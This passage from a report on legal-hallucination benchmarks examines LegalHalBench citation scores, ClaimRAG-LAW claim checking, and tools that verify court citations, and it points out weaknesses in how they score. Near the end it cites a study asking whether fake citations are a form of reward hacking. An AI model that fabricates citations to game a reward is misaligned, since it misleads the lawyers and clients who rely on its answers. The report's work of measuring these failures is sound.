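|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.6% | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.0% | 6.6 | 8.7 |
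| GLM4 Chat 9B | 6.5% | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 7.5% | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| LexiLaw | 17.6% | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| wisdomInterrogatory | 18.1% | 5.4 | 8.5 |

The best NHSR in the paper is 38.4%, from a version of GLM4 that Hu and colleagues trained themselves.

Larger models did not always have higher statute rates. LexiLaw and wisdomInterrogatory, two small models with extra training on Chinese legal material, quoted statutes correctly more often than Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than 50 times as large. Qwen2, a general Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, also did better than Llama 3.1 405B. A likely reason is that the Chinese models had seen the text of Chinese statutes more often in training.

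The truthfulness scores all lie between 8.4 and 9.3, a narrow range that understates the differences between models if few answers contradict the law. In that case, nearly all answers score between 6 (neutral) and 10 (directly supported). If every answer were either neutral or directly supported, a score of 8.4 would mean that 60% were directly supported, and 9.3 would mean about 83%. The real mix of grades is unpublished, so these percentages only illustrate how the scale compresses differences. Hu and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's first place to its broad knowledge and its conservative approach to legal questions. Caution does help on this scale, since vague advice is unlikely to score below 6.

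Quoting statutes correctly and giving truthful advice were almost unrelated across the eight models. Their rank correlation was about −0.2.

Exact recall may still be relevant to legal ability. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, asked 32 models to recite German provisions from memory and, separately, to write full legal opinions on 81 exam-style cases. Models that recited better also wrote better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Zubaer and colleagues caution that this does not prove that knowing the statutes causes better opinions, and a stronger model may be better at both. But the strong relationship among 32 models suggests that the weak one in LegalHalBench is due more to its small group of models and compressed truthfulness scale than to recall being irrelevant.

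No LegalHalBench scores appear to have been published for newer models. Recent papers mostly cite it as a point of comparison. For instance, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, object that it covers few legal tasks and tests only single answers from memory. Any new scores would need careful interpretation, because the questions and answers are public and later models may have trained on them. Zubaer and colleagues keep their exam cases private for this reason.

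*CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on slightly newer models, using a test built from all 306 Chinese national statutes. In one task, ten models had to give the article number of a provision from its text and the version of the law it came from. Doubao-1.5-Pro named the right article 58.8% of the time, ahead of DeepSeek-V3 at 56.1% and DeepSeek-R1 at 55.8%. Qwen-2.5-Max came fourth at 24.1%, and GPT-4.1 scored lower. On average, accuracy fell to about a third of these levels when the models also had to name the right paragraph.

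This task is easier than LegalHalBench because the model already has the law's name and the correct text, but harder because it includes obscure statutes that a law firm's clients rarely ask about. The results suggest that in early 2025, errors in the article number alone were enough to make many citations fail. The models are now well out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

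### Agreement with lawyers

Hu and colleagues checked their automatic scores against the judgments of three lawyers, using 100 question-and-answer pairs for the statute rate and 100 for the other two scores.

| Score | What the lawyers did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| NHSR | Labelled the cited statute as hallucinated or not, with the majority deciding | 98% accuracy |
| Relevance | Gave scores, which were averaged | Rank correlation 0.820, linear correlation 0.821 |
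| Truthfulness | Gave scores, which were averaged | Rank correlation 0.617, linear correlation 0.707 |

The 98% accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many of the sampled citations were hallucinated. The eight models in the earlier table have an average NHSR of about 9%, so on an even mix of their citations, a program that called everything hallucinated would be right about 91% of the time. The sample may also have included citations from the specially trained models, in which case that program would do worse. To rule out the possibility that the 98% mostly reflects a high share of hallucinated citations, Hu and colleagues would have to report the check's accuracy separately for citations that the lawyers accepted and those they rejected. The sample is also small, so with 98 correct out of 100, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99%.

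For relevance and truthfulness, the correlation shows whether the judge and the lawyers rank answers similarly, but not whether they give similar scores. A judge that scored every answer two points higher than the lawyers did would still correlate perfectly with them. The agreement study therefore cannot show whether the high truthfulness scores are deserved or the judge scores answers too high.

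A linear correlation of 0.707 means that the lawyers' scores account for about half of the variation in the judge's. Random errors largely cancel out in an average over nearly 2,000 answers, so the ranking of models could still be sound, but systematic errors do not. Zubaer and colleagues list self-preference, where a judge favours its own writing, among the known faults of LLM judges. The judge, GPT-4-turbo, is an OpenAI model, and the two OpenAI models came first and second on truthfulness in the earlier table, though that may reflect real quality. Comparing the judge's scores with the lawyers' separately for each model would help to settle this, but the published results do not include this comparison.

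The paper also omits how often the three lawyers agreed. If lawyers often disagree about truthfulness, 0.617 may be close to the best any judge could achieve.

### Which text counts as correct

The low statute rates depend heavily on the rule for comparing texts, which the paper leaves unclear. As printed in the appendix, the rule requires the answer to contain the full text of the real provision.

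This check would reject many accurate quotations. Article 1053, for example, has a second paragraph, which gives the spouse one year to request the annulment after learning of the illness. A model that quoted only the first paragraph, word for word, would fail, and the NHSR in the four-citation example would drop from 33% to 0%. The check would also pass an answer that quoted the whole article and added an invented sentence, because the answer would still contain the complete real text.

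The printed rule may be backwards. If the real provision must contain the answer's text, correct excerpts pass and invented additions fail. This reading fits one of the relevance prompts, which gives full marks to an excerpt of the reference statute. It also fits the lawyers' 98% agreement with the check, which would be unlikely if the check often rejected accurate excerpts. But the reversed rule would also pass a quotation of Article 1053 that left out the one-year limit, and a husband who relied on it could lose his right to an annulment.

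Accurate paraphrases are a problem under either version. When a language model does the extraction, it is instructed to find the "actual content" of each statute and put it in quotation marks. An answer that correctly paraphrased Article 1053 could therefore look like a misquotation.

A citation can fail even when the article is real, so a rate of 0.8% does not mean that GPT-4o mini invented 99% of the articles it cited. Many of the failures may resemble its answer on annulment, which gave a real article number and roughly the right idea but the wrong text. Others may be excerpts or paraphrases that a lawyer would accept. The published results do not show how many citations failed on the name, the number or the text.

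*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* used a looser rule, under which quoted content failed only if it contradicted the original. It counted 14.8% of the mentions of laws as hallucinated, while GPT-4o's rate on LegalHalBench was 84.0%. The difference in definition probably explains a good part of this gap, but not all of it, because the countries, tasks and models also differ. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that test designers state how strict their check is, since a document can exist even though the cited article or quotation does not.

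### The database behind the check

The main text and the appendix also differ on what a citation is compared with. In the main text, it is the "golden reference statute", which would normally mean the provision listed for that question. In the appendix, it is the nearest provision in a database of real statutes. Under the first reading, a model that correctly quotes a real and helpful provision still fails if the lawyers did not list it. Under the second, any real provision passes, even one about road safety in an answer about inheritance.

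The appendix is probably the better guide to NHSR. Hu and colleagues introduce the relevance score partly to handle statutes that contain no hallucination but are barely relevant to the question. Such statutes would be unlikely to pass NHSR if it compared citations only with the question's reference statutes.

If so, the result depends on what the database contains, and the paper describes it only as a database of real statutes. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) collected 400 answers by four models to questions about Ukrainian law and checked whether each cited article appeared in a database of citations from court decisions. With a small early version of the database, 15% to 21% of the citations looked hallucinated. With a much larger version built ten weeks later, the figure for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%, and the models ranked in a different order.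 All 54 citations flagged using the small database were to real articles.

LegalHalBench may have less of this problem, because a list of statutes is easier to complete than a list of everything that courts have cited. If a provision were missing, however, the program would match a citation of it to the most similar provision on the list and report a wrong number or a wrong text, in addition to lowering the model's score.

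Old laws can cause the opposite error. China's Civil Code replaced the separate statutes on marriage, inheritance, property and torts on 1 January 2021, and it repeats many of their rules in similar words. Article 10 of the old Marriage Law made a marriage void if one spouse had a disease that medically ruled out marriage and was still uncured after the wedding. If the database still contains that law, a model that quotes Article 10 to the husband today would pass the check. If the database contains both old and new laws, the program might match a correct quotation from the Civil Code to a similar article in a repealed statute and mark the correct name and number as wrong.

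Such mistakes are plausible, because Xu and colleagues found 424 versions of the 306 statutes in their collection, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recited an outdated version when they asked for a particular one. A dated list of the statutes in the LegalHalBench database would let other researchers check for both errors.

### Missing citations

NHSR covers only the provisions that a model quotes. Leaving out the decisive provision does not lower the score, and a model can raise its rate by quoting only the few provisions it can reproduce reliably. It can also avoid the check by citing article numbers without their text. Hu and colleagues do not report how many citations each model produced or how many the program dropped, so readers cannot tell whether a high rate comes from better recall or from fewer quotations.

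If a model quotes nothing, N is zero and the rate is undefined. The formula appears to pool the citations from all answers. If so, an answer without quotations doesn't affect the rate, and an answer with ten counts ten times as much as an answer with one. Ovcharov instead defines an answer without citations as perfectly grounded, but leaves such answers out of the published averages. Including them as perfect would raise a model's score for citing no law.

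A newer test by the same lead author takes a different approach. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ChJGBench*, ask models to write the reasoning and decision for 3,462 Chinese court cases. They compare the provisions that a model cites with those in the real judgment, by name and article number only, and calculate an F1 score for each case:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's citations that are in the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the model cited. Suppose the reference list for the husband's question consists of Article 1053 and Article 1054, which sets out the effects of an annulment. The earlier answer cited Articles 1050, 1052, 1053 and 1054, so its precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 0.67. An answer that cited only Article 1053 would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%,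 so its F1 would also be 0.67. If that answer quoted Article 1053 in full, its NHSR would be 100%.

Unlike NHSR, the F1 score therefore penalizes omissions and counts citations without text. But it never checks the text, so the invented rule about property under Article 1054 earns full credit. It also penalizes a suitable provision that the court did not cite. Using both scores on the same answers could show whether a model chooses the right provisions and whether it quotes them correctly.

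## Scoring an answer claim by claim

A citation score covers only part of an answer. Users also rely on the sentences around the citations, which may state who has a duty, when a deadline expires or which exceptions apply. Claim-by-claim scoring, which Min and colleagues used for biographies, covers these sentences too.

In May 2026, a team at the University of Luxembourg released ClaimRAG-LAW, which applies this method to RAG systems. It has 317 questions with reference answers, 149 in English on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and 168 in French on Luxembourg's Civil Code. The team tested eight systems. In August, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed the hallucinations in those systems' answers more closely.

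### Questions from GPT-4, checked by a legal expert

GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the reference answers. The team gave it passages of about 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words) from the two laws and asked it to write a question only if the passage contained enough to answer it. For harder questions, GPT-4 received many neighbouring passages and had to combine at least two. A bilingual expert with a doctorate in law then spent 55 hours checking that each question made sense and that its answer was correct, and labelling the type of question and the kind of person likely to ask it.

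Most of the questions (268) are general research questions, which ask for an explanation of rules and conditions. Another 33 ask for a particular fact, 13 contain a false premise, and 3 depend on a jurisdiction or date.

This method is cheap to run, but every question starts from a passage that GPT-4 has judged sufficient to answer it. Real users often ask questions that have no settled legal answer. GPT-4 also labels the claims and is one of the tested models, so the scores may be biased towards answers that resemble its own. Only one expert reviewed the material, so there is no measure of how often a second expert would have disagreed.

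### Splitting answers into triplets

The team extracted and labelled claims with RefChecker, which Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) developed for general text. It turns each statement into a triplet of subject, relation and object. For example, "Article 1 states that the regulation aims to protect natural persons" becomes (Article 1, aims to protect, natural persons). A language model then compares the triplet with a text and labels the triplet as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

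Hu, Ru and colleagues tried several ways of dividing 2,100 answers from seven models into parts to check. Checking triplets and then combining the labels gave F1 scores about 10 points higher, on average, than checking each answer as a whole. Checking short phrases worked less well than checking whole sentences, partly because the phrases overlapped. The answers came from general questions and tasks, and the researchers left law to future work.

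They also warn that triplets can be too restrictive. Their example is (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. This problem often arises with legal rules because they depend on dates, conditions and exceptions. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organization must report a data breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The triplet (organization, must report, breach) omits the exception, so it is broader than the rule, and a checker could reasonably label it true or false.

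### What the scores measure

The scores come from RAGChecker, which Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) designed to show whether an error comes from the search or from the writing. It compares each claim in a system's answer with the reference answer and with the retrieved passages. A passage counts as relevant if it supports at least one claim in the reference answer.

- **Precision** is the share of the system's claims that the reference answer supports.
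- **Recall** is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the system's answer.
- **Faithfulness** is the share of the system's claims that the retrieved passages support.
- **Relevant noise sensitivity** is the share of the system's claims that are absent from the reference answer but supported by a relevant passage.
- **Irrelevant noise sensitivity** is the share that are absent from the reference answer but supported by an irrelevant passage.
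- **Hallucination** is the share that neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports.

Ru and colleagues call a claim "incorrect" if the reference answer does not support it, so even a true claim is "incorrect" if the reference answer leaves it out.

Suppose a user asks how quickly an organization has to report a data breach to the regulator. The reference answer contains two claims: the deadline is 72 hours after the organization learns of the breach, where feasible, and a late report must give reasons for the delay. The search returns Article 33, which contains both claims, and Article 34, which contains neither. The five claims in the system's answer are made up for this example.

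| Claim | Supported by | Counts as | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization has 72 hours, where feasible | Reference answer and Article 33 | Precision | Yes |
| A contractor processing the data must tell the organization without undue delay | Article 33 | Relevant noise | Yes |
| The organization must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high | Article 34 | Irrelevant noise | Yes |
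| Reporting late can lead to a fine | Neither | Hallucination | Yes |
| The report must go by registered post | Neither | Hallucination | No |

Precision is 20%, recall is 50%, faithfulness is 60% and hallucination is 40%. Yet four of the five claims are true. The rule on fines is in Article 83, which the search did not return.

### Low hallucination beside low precision

Every claim falls into exactly one of four groups, so precision, the two noise sensitivities and hallucination add up to 100%, apart from small discrepancies such as those from rounding. The table shows some of the ClaimRAG-LAW results. Each system combines a search method with a model that writes the answer. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5 ranks them by similarity of meaning.

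| System | Law | Precision | Relevant noise | Irrelevant noise | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | GDPR | 45.0% | 48.5% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | GDPR | 49.6% | 47.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | GDPR | 59.8% | 28.8% | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | Civil law | 43.6% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 17.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | Civil law | 66.4% | 28.7% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | Civil law | 69.7% | 18.6% | 8.5% | 3.3% |

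In the first row, hallucination is only 4.6%, although fewer than half of the claims match the reference answer. Most of the rest are supported by a relevant passage but missing from the reference answer. Many of these could be accurate statements of law that go beyond the question, like the contractor's duty in the example. Models may misread or over-generalize relevant passages, as the Luxembourg team suggests, but the score can't show this because the checker has labelled these claims as supported by the passage.

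The passages in this test come from the two laws, so a claim that accurately repeats a passage usually states current law correctly, even if it is irrelevant to the question. In a larger collection that includes repealed statutes or overruled cases, false statements of current law could be counted as noise rather than hallucination, leaving the hallucination score low.

A rival scheme labels false and irrelevant claims separately. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, based it on interviews with four lawyers about how they review answers. A language model labels each claim as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important claims that are missing. The scores are:

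correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing)

In the data breach example, a strict judge might label the deadline correct, the registered post incorrect and the other three claims irrelevant, and list the rule about giving reasons as missing. Correctness would be 50%, precision 25% and recall 50%. These scores show that the answer contains a false statement as well as padding, which RAGChecker's precision of 20% does not show.

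But relevance is a matter of opinion, and the judge is unreliable. Its relevance scores, which combine precision and recall, had a correlation of 0.37 with legal experts' scores on contract questions from Robin AI, the legal technology company where most of the researchers worked. On a public set of contract questions, the correlation was 0.35.

RAGChecker did better in its own validation, though the two results are not directly comparable. Annotators compared 280 pairs of answers across ten subject areas, none of which was law. Their overall preferences had a correlation of 0.62 with RAGChecker's scores, while two annotators had a correlation of 0.70 with each other. For correctness alone, the correlations were 0.50 with RAGChecker and 0.64 between annotators. The annotators could see criticism of each answer that GPT-4 had written by comparing it with the reference answer, which may have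 drawn them towards RAGChecker's standard.

### How often the tool agrees with the expert

The Luxembourg team tested RefChecker on legal text by using it to extract 968 claims from 152 reference answers that the expert had accepted. The expert judged 838 of these claims (87%) valid, meaning complete and coherent. The published accuracy is higher, at 98.0% for the GDPR and 98.7% for civil law, but those percentages are based on only 851 of the 968 claims. The test did not measure how many claims RefChecker missed. When Hu, Ru and colleagues checked 30 general answers, they found that GPT-4 had extracted about 92% of the claims it should have.

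The expert and RefChecker then labelled the valid claims separately.

| Expert's label | GDPR: claims | GDPR: F1 | Civil law: claims | Civil law: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 295 | 78.6% | 284 | 85.7% |
| Neutral | 151 | 70.1% | 77 | 57.5% |
| Contradiction | 7 | 4.4% | 24 | 28.1% |

Overall, the two agreed on roughly 72% of the GDPR claims and 75% of the civil law claims. GPT-4's accuracy on general text in a RAG setting was similar, at 77%, so the labelling was not much worse for law. But RefChecker was poor at detecting contradictions. On the GDPR, its precision and recall imply that it found one of the seven contradictions and raised almost 40 false alarms. On civil law, it found 8 of 24 and raised 25 false alarms.

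One possible cause is that the model relies on its own knowledge rather than the supplied text. Hu, Ru and colleagues saw this in tests of Claude 2, which often labelled neutral claims as contradictions.

The errors do not cancel out, so a rate based on RefChecker's labels would be too high by several percentage points. The expert found that the text did not support 35% of the GDPR claims and 26% of the civil law claims, while RefChecker's labels imply about 44% and 32%.

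It is also surprising that 259 of the 838 claims were neutral or contradictory relative to the source passage, since all of them came from reference answers that the expert had already accepted as correct. This may be partly because the expert counted a claim as entailed only if the passage supported it explicitly, whereas lawyers often combine a rule with a definition or a cross-reference elsewhere in the statute. Taranukhin and Shwartz label claims that follow in this way "inferential support". The three-way scheme has no such label, so these claims must be counted as having either explicit support or none. Some of the reference answers may also contain unsupported statements, in which case a system that repeats them gets credit for precision.

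### Rates for claims and for answers

The follow-up study reports both claim-level and answer-level rates for the eight systems.

| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claim-level | GDPR: answer-level | Civil law: claims per answer | Civil law: claim-level | Civil law: answer-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
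| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model here, and the other three are now mainly of historical interest.

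Das and colleagues define a hallucinated claim as one that is neutral or contradictory. But all 16 claim-level rates are identical to the RAGChecker hallucination scores published in May, which count only claims that neither the reference answer nor any passage supports. The rates therefore leave out everything that RAGChecker classifies as noise.

The study names BM25 with GPT-5 as the most robust system. On the GDPR, 30 of that system's 149 answers contained at least one hallucination, the same number as for E5 with GPT-4. The GPT-5 answers were more than twice as long, so the share of their claims that were hallucinated was half as high. Which system is better depends on whether the user wants a detailed answer or one with little to check.

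The French results for BM25 need particular caution. RAGChecker also measures the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the retrieved passages. This share depends on the search and not on the model that writes the answer, so it should be about the same for every model that uses BM25. In French it was about 65% for Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B but over 90% for GPT-4 and GPT-5. With E5 it was close to 80% for all four. The two weaker models probably received worse passages with BM25, although the reason is unclear. The gap between 17.9% for Llama3-8B and 1.2% for GPT-5 therefore probably reflects differences in the passages as well as in the models. With E5, where the search results were similar, the gap was much smaller, at 11.2% against 4.9%.

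### Working out one rate from the other

If every claim has the same chance c of being hallucinated, and errors occur independently, an answer with n claims contains at least one hallucination with probability

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the claim-level hallucination rate c is 1.5% and the number of claims per answer n averages 17.9. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain a hallucination. The observed rate was 20.1%, so errors were spread across answers almost as if they were independent. Despite the low claim-level rate, about one answer in five contained a hallucination because the answers were long.

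For BM25 with Llama3-8B on civil law, the share of claims that are hallucinated (c) is 17.9% and answers average 6.1 claims (n). If errors were independent, about 70% of answers would contain at least one hallucinated claim, or around 66% after allowing for variation in answer length. The observed rate was only 45.8%, so the errors must have clustered in some of the answers. Of 168 answers, 91 had no hallucinated claims, 33 had one and 44 had two or more. Such clustering would be expected if a failed search leaves the model with nothing useful to write from.

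Das and colleagues conclude that most hallucinated answers contain a single unsupported claim. Across all systems and both laws, 397 of the 654 hallucinated answers (61%) do, but the conclusion does not hold for Llama3-8B or Mixtral-8x7B with BM25 on civil law. E5 with GPT-5 produced one answer with eight hallucinated claims and one with nine. Neither rate shows such answers, and in the answer-level rate each counts the same as an answer with one small error.

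### Strict rates that are higher than the ordinary ones

The follow-up study also reports strict rates, which count only contradictions. If the ordinary rate counts both neutral and contradictory claims as hallucinations, the strict rate cannot exceed it. Yet on civil law, the strict claim-level rate was higher than the ordinary one for five of the eight systems. For BM25 with GPT-5, the strict rate was 6.1% and the ordinary rate 1.2% at the claim level, and 16.6% and 8.3% at the answer level.

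The two rates must therefore use different definitions. Most likely, the ordinary rate excludes any claim that a retrieved passage or the reference answer supports, while the strict rate counts every claim that contradicts one of them. A claim that contradicts the reference answer but agrees with a retrieved passage would then raise only the strict rate.

This undermines one of the study's interpretations. Das and colleagues treat a large gap between the two rates, such as 5.6% and 1.5% for E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, as a sign that most hallucinations are unsupported rather than contradicted. The gap is only meaningful if both rates count the same claims.

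The strict rates also depend on the contradiction label, which RefChecker assigns least reliably. In the comparison with the expert, RefChecker labelled about 8% of the GDPR claims as contradictions, but only 1.5% were. The strict rates, which are meant to be a conservative estimate of serious errors, may therefore overstate contradictions several times over.

### Question types and users

Results for the less common question types come from very few questions. Eight false-premise questions covered the GDPR and five covered civil law, so a single answer changes the hallucination rate by 12.5 or 20 percentage points, respectively. BM25 with Mixtral-8x7B hallucinated in all five civil law answers but in one of the eight on the GDPR. Das and colleagues call the results for false-premise and factual questions preliminary.

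One of the false-premise questions asks how the GDPR requires organizations to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems accepted the premise and built on it. These questions are also awkward to score claim by claim. A good answer states that the duty does not exist, but statutes rarely list duties they do not impose, so the passages may contain nothing that supports the statement. The score then depends on whether the reference answer makes the same point in similar terms.

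The search method made a large difference on the 24 factual questions about civil law. Llama3-8B hallucinated in 75% of its answers with BM25 and in 25% with E5.

The study also compares questions that a citizen, a civil officer or a legal expert might ask, and concludes that non-experts' questions are particularly difficult. The evidence is mixed. On civil law, the answer-level rate for Llama3-8B with BM25 was 80.0% on citizens' questions and 26.2% on experts' questions. But citizens' questions had the lower rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of system and law. For GPT-5 with BM25, the rates on the GDPR were 0% for citizens and 23.1% for experts. The three systems with higher rates for citizens on civil law all used BM25, and two of them were the systems with poor search results.

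The labels also do not describe real users, because GPT-4 wrote the questions and the expert then decided who might ask them. The questions are tidy and have clear answers, so they do not test Lou and Shin's concern about people who leave out facts or misunderstand the law.

### New questions written by an expert

As a further check, Das and colleagues tested six of the eight systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert, half on each law. They report that the main trends held and the rankings were consistent. Llama3-8B remained among the worst models, but the results at the top changed.

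| System | GDPR: claim-level | GDPR: answer-level | Civil law: claim-level | Civil law: answer-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 15.8% | 42.3% | 15.9% | 40.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 5.8% | 18.3% | 3.1% | 9.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 7.2% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 33.8% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 12.6% | 25.4% | 14.1% | 33.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 1.9% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.9% | 18.3% | 8.7% | 25.4% |

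GPT-4 had lower hallucination rates than GPT-5 with both search methods and on both laws. In the main test, this was true only with E5. BM25 with GPT-5 was the best system on the original civil law questions, but its rate rose from 8.3% of answers to 33.8%, the same as E5 with Llama3-8B.

Some of these differences are small. On the GDPR, 18.3% and 22.5% correspond to 13 and 16 answers out of 71. But the difference on civil law, 7 answers compared with 24, is unlikely to be due to chance.

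GPT-4's role in writing the original questions cannot easily explain the change, because GPT-4 did relatively better on questions written by a person. Length explains part of the difference in answer-level rates, since GPT-5 made 4.9 claims per civil law answer with BM25 and GPT-4 made 2.7. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5's claim-level rate was almost four times as high. GPT-5 may have added more information from its training. The score would count such additions as hallucinations even if they were true, so a lawyer would have to review the flagged claims to find out how many were false.

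GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on the strict rates, scoring lower in every comparison except one tie. Das and colleagues infer that GPT-5 is better at avoiding severe hallucinations. That may be right, but the inference relies on RefChecker's contradiction labels.

The new set also has many more false-premise questions, with 26 on the GDPR and, judging by the published percentages, 31 on civil law. BM25 with GPT-5 had produced no hallucinations on the 13 original false-premise questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%. On the new ones, it hallucinated in 18 of 57 answers, or 32%. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9 of the 57 with BM25 and 5 with E5. On the GDPR, all six systems had their highest answer-level hallucination rate on false-premise questions. On civil law, only two did, and the other four did worst on factual questions.

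## Checking whether a cited source exists and supports the claim

The hallucination rates for ClaimRAG-LAW depend on a checker that often mislabelled claims. Other researchers have tested checkers on citations and claims whose status they already knew. The best checkers now find nearly all citations to nonexistent cases, but they are less reliable at judging whether a real case supports a claim. Checkers' mistakes can considerably change a measured hallucination rate.

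### Questions about real cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested what four models knew about US federal cases. They sampled 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of federal courts and asked the models fourteen kinds of question about them. For nine kinds, a program could check the answers against existing databases. These included which court decided the case, who wrote the opinion and what year the Supreme Court overruled it. The hallucination rate was the share of questions that the model answered wrongly, and refusals did not count as hallucinations.

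Across these nine tasks, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. Both models are from 2023, so these figures are outdated. All four models did better on Supreme Court cases than on lower-court cases.

The simplest question was whether a given case was real. The models did well on it, partly because they tended to answer "yes" and every case in the main test was real. This habit led to errors when Dahl and colleagues also asked about fake cases. Llama 2 had the opposite problem in a separate test of false premises. It seemed good at rejecting questions about dissents that a judge had never written, but it often did so by denying that a real case or judge existed. A test of existence therefore needs both real and invented cases.

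### Contradictions as a lower bound

No database lists the correct answer to a question such as "What is the central holding of this case?" For the remaining five tasks, Dahl and colleagues asked each model the same question twice, with a setting that lets its answers vary. GPT-4 then judged whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be wrong:

hallucination rate ≥ number of contradictory pairs ÷ number of questions

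For central holdings, the lower bound was at least 63%. It is a lower bound because the method misses an error when a model gives the same wrong answer twice. For example, GPT-4 tended to say in both answers that a lawsuit had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although the Court often sends cases back to a lower court.

The formula gives a lower bound on the share of questions for which at least one of the two answers is wrong. One answer in a contradictory pair may be right, so the minimum error rate for individual answers is half as high, or about 32% for central holdings.

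Liu and colleagues later checked how many errors the contradiction test misses by comparing 300 of these holdings, one for each case, with the decisions in Westlaw. The test had passed 115 holdings, but only 42 of the 300 were correct. At least 73 of the consistent answers were therefore wrong, which makes consistency weak evidence that a statement about a case is true. In total, 86% of the holdings were hallucinated, compared with the 62% that the test had flagged. The rate in a random sample may have been even higher, because Liu and colleagues had deliberately chosen consistent answers where they could.

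### Checking the citations in court briefs

The rest of Liu and colleagues' test set, LePhantomCite, consists of 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before they could have used ChatGPT. The researchers inserted errors into half of the excerpts. Some citations did not match any case, or paired one case's name with another's reference. Others had a wrong page number, a quotation with a word or two replaced, or a false account of what the court held. Including the 300 holdings, the set contains 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with errors.

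The strongest checkers were agents, models that can search and read documents over several steps. They could use the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The table shows how many errors two of them found in the 390 test excerpts. Precision is the share of flagged passages that contained an error.

| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
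| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Precision over all types | 40.8% | 76.1% |

The 100% result for non-existent cases comes from an easy version of the task. Liu and colleagues made sure the citations were false by using series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". The invented *Varghese* citation was more convincing because it used a real series and volume.

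Wrong page citations are hard to find partly because page numbers often come from commercial publishers and can be missing from free databases. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Another practical problem is that about six in ten of the GPT-5 agent's flags were false alarms. That share would be even larger for a careful brief, which contains fewer errors than these excerpts. But the agents also found more than ten errors made by the original lawyers, such as "587 U.S. 460" for 567 U.S. 460.

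Many false alarms occur because a CourtListener lookup cannot find a correct citation. The test excerpts contained 132 such citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, the GPT-5 agent 25% and Claude Code about 11%. When the lookup failed, Claude Code often searched for the opinion instead, which can confirm that the case exists but doesn't check the reference number.

Ovcharov's Ukrainian results showed that an incomplete database can make real citations look fabricated. One remedy is to add a third verdict for citations that can't be verified. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which covers academic as well as legal citations, classifies a US case as unverifiable rather than fabricated if CourtListener has no match for it. Of 40,840 citations in all fields, 21.7% were classified as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. Even if every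 "fabricated" verdict is right, the true share of fabrications could be from 43% to 78%, depending on how many of the unverifiable citations are also fabricated. Studies that report only two verdicts don't show this uncertainty.

### Matching sentences with statutes and cases

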